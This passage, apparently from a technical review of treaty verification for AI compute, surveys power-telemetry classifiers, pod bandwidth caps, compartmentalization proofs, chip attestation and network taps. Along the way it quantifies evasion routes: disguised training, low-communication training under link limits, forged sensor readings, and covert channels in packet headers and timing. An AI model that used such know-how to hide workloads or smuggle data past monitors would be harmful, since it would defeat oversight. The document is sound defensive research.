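
false alarms a day.

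Now suppose that 250 servers, or 1% of the total, are secretly training without disguising it. They produce about 5,900 correct alarms a day, while the other servers produce about 18,200 false ones. The classifier catches 98.9% of the training windows, but only a quarter of the alarms are real because there are 99 servers that aren't training for every one that is. If disguise lowers detection to 43%, only about one alarm in eight is real.

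The verifier can do much better by pooling the readings. Let a server trigger an alarm only if at least 8 of its 24 windows in a day get the training label. For an innocent server, the probability of this is

Σ C(24, j) × 0.0306^j × 0.9694^(24−j), summed from j = 8 to 24,

or about 3.6 × 10^−7. Across 25,000 servers, that is one false alarm every 110 days. The rule catches a server that trains all day almost without fail if it is undisguised. At 43% detection per window, it catches the server on about 87% of days.

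This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that, given what a server is doing, an error in one window does not make an error in the next more likely. Real servers often do the same job all day, so the assumption can fail badly. In the extreme case, the 3.06% error rate comes entirely from 3.06% of the servers, whose jobs the classifier always misclassifies as training. The same 765 servers would then trigger an alarm every day, however many readings the verifier pooled.

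*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied a published classifier to new recordings and found that it labelled all 24 windows of prefill as training. If a data centre dedicated servers to prefill, such a classifier would mistake them for training servers.

Counting labels across the whole centre has the same weakness. The hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example needed about 16% of the centre's capacity for 90 days. At 43% detection, such a run would raise the share of windows labelled as training from 3.1% to 9.4%, an obvious change in 600,000 labels. But the share would rise just as much if the prover moved 6.5% of its servers to innocent work that the classifier always mislabels as training.

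Kimpson and colleagues compare each five-minute window of power readings with 5,000 simulated innocent windows and calculate p, roughly the fraction of innocent windows that look at least as much like training. Each window gets a score of 1/(2√p), so a window with p = 0.01 scores 5. For an innocent facility, the score averages no more than 1. The verifier multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. This keeps the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% however long the monitoring lasts, so the verifier can stop at any time.

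In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In most of the runs it missed, the product did not tend to grow, so waiting longer would not have helped. This test also requires independence, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms in a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulations. They advise calibrating against that facility's own readings.

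### Are the two classes converging?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the more fundamental objection that training and inference may come to leave similar traces. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case because, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it spends most of its time generating rollouts, not adjusting weights. In the earlier example with three generated tokens for each one used in training, rollouts took up four-fifths of the chip-hours. Even a perfect classifier would label those hours as inference, so the verifier would count only a fifth of the run as training.

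Other workloads are harder to tell apart. Fine-tuning that adjusts only a small share of a model's weights has a shorter optimiser update, which leaves less for a sensor to detect. Large batches of inference, such as bulk evaluations, can repeat synchronised forward passes and produce a rhythm like training's.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics limits how closely training can resemble inference. The backward pass makes training on a token take about three times as much energy as inference on it, and an operator can't skip that pass without giving up the training. They are right about the energy per token, but the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed, and training on one million can use the same energy as inference on three million. Communication between chips seems a better way to tell them apart, since ordinary large-scale training has to share gradients. This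 is also why some proposals would limit the links between groups of chips. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could weaken that signal too.

Kimpson proposes a different test, which checks whether a chip is doing its declared work rather than whether it is training. The verifier records the current that a chip draws during each declared type of work, and later looks for departures from those recordings. On one Nvidia H200, this caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. A single event is a weak basis for an error rate, but at that rate 200,000 chips would produce about 545,000 false alarms a day.

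The alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless simulation rather than training. The recordings must also be complete and honestly made. With one flawed set, the monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor on work known to be training.

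Comparing chip telemetry with declared work helps when inference changes, because the verifier can record the new kind of inference too, but it doesn't help with rollouts that a prover declares as serving customers.

### Who controls the sensor?

The prover's own software reads the NVML counters. Gargiulo and Kulp note that it could report invented values, or replay readings from a permitted job while the chip does something else. A better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings, forge them on the way to the verifier or replace the monitoring program. Meeting those conditions requires protected sensors on the chips, which a rival state would have to trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the chip nor its host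 computer can be trusted, though it presents them as a complement to other safeguards.

Power readings can miss activity even when nobody has tampered with them. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the built-in power sensor on Nvidia's A100 and H100 sampled only 25% of the running time. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's software now offers instantaneous readings, but updates them only about ten times a second. That rate is adequate for patterns that last several seconds, but too slow to show an optimiser update in any detail.

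A verifier could install its own sensor instead. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using five seconds of these readings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also tested four strategies for disguising training. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training disguised by three of them and 48–88% of the training disguised by the fourth, and an additional rule raised that last figure to at least 98%. The prover can't forge these readings in software, but the verifier needs a probe on every accelerator it wants to monitor, inside a rival's data centre.

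A meter on the building's power supply would be far less intrusive. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of windows. Nobody has yet confirmed this with measurements from a real facility. The meter would also detect smaller training runs that the treaty allows, and it would be hard to tell which run a signal came from.

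Monitoring from outside the site is unlikely to be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish it from other industrial users, and the facility exchanges gradients only over its internal network. Between hostile states, sensors that the verifier owns and guards inside the site seem better, even though the evidence for them comes from one chip and a simulation.

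### What a label reveals

The labels take up far less space than the raw telemetry. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 200,000 accelerators add up to about 620 gigabytes a day, while one yes-or-no label per server per hour comes to 75 kilobytes a day for the whole centre. If both sides can trust a classifier that runs on the prover's premises, only the labels need to leave the site.

Raw telemetry can reveal commercially sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari call the method privacy-preserving because the counters contain no weights, training data or customer requests, but a rival with the full readings could still see when customer demand peaks and roughly how much memory a model occupies. Fast external probes can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical signals.

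The labels reveal how the prover divides its chips between training and inference, and when a long training run starts and ends. A rival might use this to guess when to expect the next model. Like a compute total, the labels don't identify the model or the data.

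## Limiting the links between groups of chips

A verifier who can't reliably tell training from inference can instead make large training runs impractical. Such runs need fast links between thousands of chips, but serving a language model to customers doesn't. If inspectors can confirm that a data centre lacks those links, they don't have to work out what its chips are doing.

### Why training needs fast links

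A large training run uses many copies of the model, which combine their gradients at every step. Every weight has a gradient, so each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. A copy that serves customers takes in and sends out only text, and it does not need to communicate with the other copies.

Scher and Thiergart calculate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly on groups of 128 H100s, with one copy of the model per group, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, each group has to send and receive

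405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s.

For inference, they assume that 128 chips read 40,000 tokens of customers' text per second. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. That comes to

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s,

about 1.5 million times less than the gradients. Faster chips would not close the gap, because they speed up training and inference alike.

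### The pod

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the data centre into pods of 128 accelerators. Inside a pod, the chips keep their usual links of 400 Gb/s or more. Special network equipment limits traffic between the pod and everything else to 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, which is enough for text. At that speed, one exchange of gradients for the 405-billion-weight model would take 75 days.

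Loading the model into the pod would also take 75 days, so the equipment needs a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Such a connection would open too rarely to be much use for training. At 6.2 seconds per step, the pods would take nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges, while the research that Scher and Thiergart review covers gaps of up to about 500 steps.

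Inspectors would check, in person and by camera, that the equipment is in place and the switch is in the right position. They would also have to rule out hidden connections, and Scher and Thiergart suggest shielding each pod against radio signals. None of this requires access to the prover's code, weights or data.

A limiter is also much simpler than a processor that both sides have to trust. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a similar scheme in which each side could install its own device on the same cable, so that traffic has to pass through both. However, a state that left the treaty could quickly reconnect its pods and start training.

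Scher and Thiergart chose such a low limit because developers can train with much less communication. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique reduces traffic by a factor of 100 and that the reductions multiply. The run would then need 13.1 MB/s, still about 105 times the limit, so a run that normally takes three months would take about 26 years.

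Pods could also divide one model between them, with each pod holding some of the layers and passing its intermediate results to the next. These results are much smaller than a full set of gradients, but much larger than text because the model represents each token as thousands of numbers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the limit would hold such a run to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, whereas Meta's run processed about 2.6 million per second.

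### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by Scher and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link and measured the traffic between them. They trained two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, and ran separate models that generated text, images and video. They also trained the larger language model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps.

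| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of about 150–200 MB/s, with no traffic in between |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the limit at 1 MB/s. Apart from the initial loading of the model, all workloads other than training stayed below it, and even the DiLoCo training run stood out clearly. They conclude that the approach is promising and withstands basic attempts to evade it, but they list several major weaknesses.

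Detecting DiLoCo is easier than preventing it. The DiLoCo run transferred about 100 GB, and the ordinary run more than 10 TB. Under a hard cap of 1 MB/s, transferring 100 GB would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run's 10 TB takes about an hour and a half at 2 GB/s, so if both runs needed a similar amount of computing, the cap would slow DiLoCo roughly twentyfold. With hundredfold compression as well, the transfer would take 17 minutes and the cap would hardly slow the run. A treaty is unlikely to restrict a model of only 8 billion weights, and larger models produce more traffic. But on Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, a 1 MB/s cap would slow even the 405-billion-weight run only 13-fold.

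The stricter limit of 125 KB/s would rule out the image generation in the experiment, which used more than five times that much bandwidth to produce one image every two seconds. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and overseeing the few that handle larger files more closely. Even text may need a higher limit on newer hardware. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 current Nvidia GPUs can read 450,000 tokens per second, which at 17 bits each is nearly eight times what the stricter limit allows. The parties would have to recalculate the limit for each generation of chips.

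The prototype is also unsuitable for checking a rival state, because it runs the prover's software on the prover's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A treaty would need the physical equipment that Scher and Thiergart describe, which the experiment did not include.

### How little communication training needs

Whether the limits remain effective depends on progress in training methods that need little communication between groups of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 version of DiLoCo that exchanges parts of the model in turn while training continues, and a 2026 version that can handle hardware failures and a mix of chip types. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. The model's developers compressed the updates 146-fold with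 negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

Covenant-72B fell short of the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart assumed. Its groups exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold relative to 32-bit numbers. Relative to the 16-bit gradients in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, the total saving is about 2,200-fold. With that saving, their limit would slow the 405-billion-weight run nearly 500-fold.

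Rahman's simulations suggest that hardware costs rise steeply when the connections between sites are slow. He considers sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s each, and estimates the cost of the cheapest hardware that could perform 10^25 FLOP of training within about two years. It is $31 million with 100 Mb/s connections, $119 million with 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion with 10 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart's limit is a tenth of the slowest of these speeds, but their pods are eight times larger than Rahman's sites, so the costs don't carry over directly. The simulations also extrapolate far beyond the experiments they rely on, which used at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights.

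Rahman thinks bandwidth caps would be ineffective, but he is considering hidden sites, whose owners can buy a faster internet connection. In a declared data centre, inspectors can see the cables. His results still show that a treaty shouldn't exempt a group of chips from monitoring just because it has only an ordinary internet connection.

For a declared centre with 200,000 accelerators, a 105-fold slowdown leaves

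6.2 × 10^26 ÷ 105 ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

for a forbidden run every 90 days. That is about 1% of capacity, compared with the 6% that a good audit might leave unexplained, and the run would take about ten months to match GPT-4's training compute. The real figure is probably lower, because the run would have to combine about 1,560 copies of the model. In most of Rahman's simulations, averaging many copies is the largest source of inefficiency. However, another tenfold saving in communication would raise the residual capacity to 10%, so the limit needs regular review.

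Lucid Computing's scheme has a much looser cap of 1 Gb/s per pod, partly to leave room for images. That is 125 MB/s, so the cap alone would not slow the 405-billion-weight run if the run achieved the savings that Scher and Thiergart assume. The scheme relies more on each pod's limited memory. A pod that can serve a model with 6 trillion weights has only a small fraction of the memory needed to train one with 60 trillion. Lucid Computing also wants customers' requests to go to pods at random, which makes it hard to split a model between particular pods.

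In its brief, Lucid Computing claims a slowdown of at least 350-fold for the 60-trillion-weight model, but an AI system generated the analysis behind this figure, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to attack it. The company acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than today's largest. The scheme would also burden honest operators, because software for tasks such as searching the web would have to run outside the pods.

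### Proofs of compartmentalization

A link limit restricts how much data leaves a pod, but not what the data contains. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a test of how outputs depend on inputs. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic divides into small inputs and outputs, and a fixed program, which includes the model's weights, can reproduce each output from its own input with a limited amount of computation.

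Ordinary inference has this property. A request of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB, and the answer depends only on the request and the program, provided the program also fixes any random choices. The paper's central claim is that frontier training can't have this property, even if the developer designs a training algorithm to pass the test.

Limiting the links between groups of chips could plausibly hinder training while allowing inference, because training needs far more input. A model's final weights depend on all its training data. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 33 TB at 17 bits each, which is about 16 million times the size of a million-token inference request. Splitting the run into small steps doesn't avoid the limit, because each step also needs the weights and other stored values from the step before. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, these take up about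 6.5 TB, still 3 million times the size of the request. To make training look like inference, a developer would have to shrink both the training data and these stored values by several orders of magnitude.

To check the property, the verifier needs commitments to the program and to all traffic crossing the pods' boundaries. The verifier picks outputs at random, and a separate machine reproduces them from the committed inputs. The prover can own this machine, because the verifier only has to compare hashes. The verifier learns the number, size and timing of the messages and whether the checks succeeded, but does not see the weights, code or text. These byte-exact checks support an aggregate conclusion about the class of workload.

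This arrangement needs a trustworthy record of the boundary traffic. The verifier must also be sure that the checking machine has no hidden data or extra computing power. Otherwise, the prover could pass off the result of a long computation as the answer to a short request.

If those conditions hold, the proofs catch some training that link limits miss. Suppose a pod secretly trained a model with 405 billion weights, and each output were limited to 2 MB. The finished model would fill about 405,000 outputs that the declared program could not reproduce. A verifier who checked one output in 10,000 would expect to pick about 40 of them.

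### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a difficult case for both methods because so much of it is inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes infrastructure with separate groups of GPUs for training and inference, which the developers can expand independently. The rollouts, in which the model attempts its tasks, could therefore run in pods. They consist mostly of text, which fits through a narrow link, and a fixed program can reproduce each one from its inputs. Rollouts use four-fifths of the chip-hours in the earlier example.

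The restrictions affect the remaining fifth, when the developer adjusts the weights. The pods need the new weights for the next round of rollouts. If each pod can load a full model only once every 48 hours, it can get only 45 updates in 90 days, far fewer than developers normally make. The compartmentalization test would also reject outputs from the new weights until the prover committed to a new program. A treaty could slow reinforcement learning by limiting how often pods receive new weights, or stop it in the pods by allowing only approved weights.

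It is uncertain how much training would suffer if the rollouts came from outdated weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether link limits would prevent reinforcement learning. They also leave open whether the limits would prevent training with methods that adjust only a small share of the weights, since those updates are much smaller. Scher and Thiergart concede that the limits may not slow training substantially if generating data comes to take up most of the computation.

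A data centre that passes the test could still do most of the computing for a training run that adjusts the weights somewhere else. The claim that a centre can't pass the test and perform a frontier training run at the same time may still be true in a narrow sense, because the centre could not adjust the weights itself. With the same four-to-one split, a hidden site with 1,000 accelerators could use rollouts from 4,000 accelerators in monitored pods, giving the run five times the chip-hours of the hidden site alone. Restricting the declared chips therefore makes it more important to find undeclared ones (task 2B).

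### What a pod can still do

If the limiters work and the pods have no other connections, the verifier knows that the pods can't efficiently combine their computing power in a training run that exchanges gradients. Establishing this doesn't require anyone to read the traffic, so all of it can stay encrypted. The verifier may see how much data each pod sends, which could reveal how busy the service is. The limits don't reveal which model a pod runs or what customers use the model for.

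Each pod can still train any model that fits in its memory. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as was used to train Covenant-72B. A single pod would need more than 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the limits work for a ceiling of that size but are much less useful for a lower one. Rahman mentions a proposed agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which one pod could reach in about seven and a half months.

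Newer chips shorten that time. At the training speed Lucid Computing estimates, a pod of 72 current GPUs would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days. A treaty should therefore define a pod by its computing power and memory, not by its number of chips. It can't make pods arbitrarily small, though, because large models need many chips to run efficiently. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't even fit on eight H100s at 16-bit precision.

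The centre with 200,000 accelerators would have about 1,560 pods of 128, and each pod could train a different small model or fine-tune an existing one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use a significant amount of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could continue many of those experiments inside the pods, so link limits would do little to help an agreement meant to slow AI research as a whole.

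## Trusted hardware that signs statements about its work

A verifier who relies on link limits learns little about what happens inside a pod. The chips could supply that information by signing statements about their work. Some commercial chips can already sign a statement about the software they have loaded, a procedure called remote attestation.

### Remote attestation

Attestation takes four steps:

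1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip, where nobody should be able to read it, and keeps a record of the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.
2. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). Engineers call these hashes measurements.
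3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and that number, so the prover can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's record, and compares the measurements with the hashes of software it has already examined.

The program then runs in a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this as an isolated part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and protects it even if an attacker controls the operating system. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, interest in these environments grew with cloud computing, where customers run programs on someone else's machines. Under a treaty, the chip's statement is meant for a rival state rather than the program's owner.

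A valid report proves that a device with a particular key loaded software with particular hashes. It doesn't prove that the software is trustworthy, which the verifier has to establish by reading the code. It also doesn't show what data the software later processed or what the chip did earlier. Even the claim about what was loaded holds only if nobody else has the key and the measurement circuits work as described.

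### From loaded code to a treaty claim

For a FLOP total, the attested software has to count operations, and the verifier has to know that no count is missing. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak evidence against an adversary because Nvidia designed them for debugging. A prover could also withhold some reports. To expose this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a tally of the certificates it has issued, in storage the prover can't edit. Compute accounting could also reveal missing reports.

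To sign a statement about the class of workload, the hardware needs software that can recognise training. In the scheme Baker and colleagues outline, the prover declares whether a job is training or inference and which parts of memory hold the weights and the data. The attested software then checks the declaration against the code and data in use. It can't just look for a set of weights among the outputs, because the prover could encode the weights to look like something harmless. Baker and colleagues list this check among the field's unsolved problems.

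To identify a model, the software has to hash the weights as the chip loads them and confirm that those weights produced the outputs. The verifier also needs the hash of the approved model. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so every update requires either a new approval or a signed record of how the developer produced the new version from the old one.

### A processor beside the accelerator

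*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed for such claims. A small "guarantee processor" would sit with the accelerator inside a sealed enclosure. It would read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against the prover's declarations, and sign the results. It could also block forbidden work, but a treaty could use it for verification alone.

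The processor's position determines how much it can observe. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB/s with its own memory, 900 GB/s with neighbouring accelerators and 128 GB/s with the rest of the cluster. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour the network card, which handles only the traffic with the rest of the cluster but is much easier to replace than part of the chip. The card could also read the accelerator's memory, though they warn that a sophisticated prover might be able to falsify those readings.

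The guarantee processor would recompute random parts of the results to confirm that the accelerator did what the prover declared. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could check roughly half a per cent of the work.

The processor issues a receipt with each result, and other processors can combine receipts into broader ones. Suppose devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a model. Other processors can combine their receipts into one showing that the model took X + Y + Z FLOP, and from that produce one showing only that the total was below the treaty's limit.

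Simply adding the totals that chips report would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 instead of 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each processor keeps a separate figure for every chip that contributed, and replaces a figure only when a higher one arrives for the same chip. At 28 bytes per chip, the log for a centre with 200,000 accelerators would be 5.6 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

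Data from outside the system need a separate rule, because a developer could bring back the results of an earlier run as supposed training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect such data, or that the system accept them only after a delay of about three months. With that delay and a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10^27 FLOP in stages.

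Receipts could also help with reinforcement learning, where telemetry fails because a rollout looks the same as a customer's answer. Each rollout would carry a receipt, and if a monitored chip used the rollout to adjust weights, the final model's total would include the compute that generated it. Petrie and Aarne note that the total might miss work on messages a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a problem. In the earlier example, with three tokens generated for every one used in training, discarded text accounts for a third of the run's FLOP. The total would probably still include most of that compute, because whenever a chip sends anything, its processor reports all the work the chip has done in the session.

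### Fine evidence, coarse disclosure

Receipts can also support claims that something did not happen. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an operator whose chips run simulations unrelated to AI. The processors would combine a month's receipts, including those for idle time, into the statement that "this set of chips was not used for AI workloads during this particular month."

Certifying that the chips ran no AI training would be harder if the chips also served models, because the processors would have to detect training and track any outputs that might later become training data. Once those outputs were sent to unmonitored machines, no receipt could show what happened to them.

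The evidence behind such a statement would be a record of every operation, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take about 10 KB per second for each accelerator. For 200,000 accelerators, this is 2 GB/s, or about 173 TB a day. No single device could store the record for long, so the processors would have to summarise it as they ran. The verifier would receive one signed sentence at the end of the month, which reveals less than the total compute or a daily count of training servers would.

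This only works if a program can translate the detailed record into the treaty's terms. A program can check whether a total exceeds a limit. But Petrie and colleagues point out that when a model searches software for security flaws, the chip can't determine whether the user intends to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### What companies offer

Chip designers sell trusted execution environments under the name "confidential computing". Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among those that have built or announced such environments for AI chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation.

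When Petrie and Aarne were writing in April 2025, Nvidia's version was still an early release that worked only within a single server, so it could not have covered a large training run. Nvidia also did not claim that it was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

Other companies build records of AI work on top of these features. According to Petrie and Aarne, EQTY Lab uses keys in the processors to sign the software that a machine loads first, and then any code or data that it loads for training. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the company claims that an auditor can check the work without receiving the underlying information. It puts the computing overhead at 10%.

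Lucid Computing, whose scheme for limiting traffic between pods appeared earlier, also sells attestation. According to Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs*, its software verifies a chip's signed report and then issues an "AI Passport". The report contains hashes of the model's weights, the code that runs safety checks, the software environment and the configuration. The hash of the safety code proves only that the chip loaded that code. Lucid presents it as proof that exactly those checks are running, but that also depends on the environment working as intended.

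Lucid Computing is also preparing a tougher test. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes installing its system in a working cluster at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks, and Lucid will not review the plan in advance.

### Can a state trust a rival's chip?

The same chip causes different problems depending on whose data centre it is in. If an American accelerator runs in a Chinese data centre, the United States may trust the signature, but China has to worry that the chip is spying. If it runs in an American data centre, China is the verifier and has to worry that the manufacturer kept a copy of the key, which would let the United States forge reports without touching the hardware.

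Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports that China is sceptical of Western verification technology. It traces this scepticism to a 2025 dispute, when US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A guarantee processor that can block forbidden work would raise the same suspicion, which is a good reason to leave that function out of a treaty between rivals.

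Baker and colleagues explain that a state relying on a rival's chip must establish that the manufactured chip matches the published design and that the design contains no backdoor. To compare a chip with its design, specialists strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. The chip industry already does this to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. The process is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and it destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues list matching the images to the design as an open research problem.

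Finding a backdoor in the design itself is harder, because the designer may have hidden it among billions of transistors. Accidental flaws are also a concern. Researchers, some working alone on small budgets, have published attacks, including physical ones, that defeat the security features of leading companies' chips. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. At Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 per H100, replacing 200,000 accelerators would cost $6 billion.

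### Tamper evidence, inspection and redundancy

Petrie and Aarne reply that verification can work even if chips are breakable, as long as a prover can't tamper with many of them without leaving traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same standard and compares it to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that some Cold War seals were breakable. But a large violation involves tampering with thousands of chips, and an inspector needs to find only one that has been tampered with.

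The sampling rule gives the number of chips to inspect. If a prover has altered 2,000 of its 200,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 300 at random will pick at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. Checking seals costs little, while stripping all 300 chips would destroy hardware worth $9 million, which is affordable for a treaty of this importance. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises an altered chip when looking at it.

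Sampling does not help against a backdoor in the design, because every chip contains it. The defence is a guarantee processor that is much simpler than an accelerator and has a design anyone can read. This is an improvement over trusting the whole accelerator, but a processor as powerful as one Blackwell computing unit is still far more complex than the minimal circuits that nuclear researchers managed to agree on.

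Redundancy seems the better answer to backdoors and copied keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and accepting any result on which at least two agree. A forger would then need two manufacturers' keys or their cooperation. In a treaty between the United States and China, the third manufacturer would have the deciding vote, and it could be hard to find one that both countries trust. Requiring all three processors to agree would avoid that problem, but a single sabotaged processor could then invalidate honest receipts. The damage would be limited if a disagreement led only to an investigation and did not stop the chips.

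Extra processors do not reassure the prover, because a rival's device would be reading its data. The prover can restrict what leaves the enclosure to a few agreed bits, but it still has to rule out hidden transmitters.

### New chips or retrofits

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a similar estimate of 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip metering in general. In April 2026, it rated such metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

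Retrofitting existing machines could take two to four years if the new parts fit easily. A different network card might be enough, and Amazon already puts its own cards in its Nvidia systems. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10–100 million. A firmware update would require no new parts, but the chips' manufacturers would have to help, because the chips accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed.

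Retrofitting is faster but less secure, because a prover can more easily separate an added part from the accelerator, and a network card cannot directly monitor traffic inside a server. A reasonable plan would be to retrofit first, rely heavily on inspections, and build the processor into later generations. But the estimate for replacing old chips assumes that companies keep buying new ones at the recent rate. A treaty that slowed those purchases would keep the less secure machines in service longer.

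## Recording all traffic at the data-centre boundary

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can instead record the traffic in the cables outside them with network taps, which copy data without interrupting it. Cankaya's system overview makes such taps the default way of collecting evidence.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, taps every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps provide much of the complete record that the sampling rule requires. A prover can leave a secret job out of its own logs, but it can't use the results outside the data centre without sending them through a tapped cable.

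### One packet on its way out

When a chatbot answers a customer's question, the software sends each token as soon as the chips have generated it, so that the text appears quickly. It wraps each token in a template of about 200 bytes that identifies the model, the time and the request. Network software then adds headers with addresses and other delivery information to form a packet.

Cankaya and colleagues place a gateway just before the machine that encrypts the packet and sends it to the customer, so the packet is still readable when it reaches the gateway.

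The gateway first rewrites parts of the headers. Some header fields can hold many different values without affecting delivery, so a prover could use them to carry data out. For example, when the data centre opens a connection, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, which can encode nearly 15 bits. At 1,000 new connections a second, that is about 160 MB a day. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers and sets any padding to zero. It also keeps a table of the original values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.

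Next, the gateway holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because packet timing can also carry information. With a 10-millisecond buffer on a 100 Gb/s link, the number of packets in each interval could still encode about 1.9 kilobits per second, and the order of packets from different connections could encode far more. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want to fix both the number of packets per connection and their order. Only the opening and closing of connections would then carry a signal. The delay hardly matters to the customer, since a model takes around 30 milliseconds to generate each token.

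Finally, a processor hashes the packet's contents, but not its headers, and sends the hash to the verifier through a separate fibre. The packet continues to the customer.

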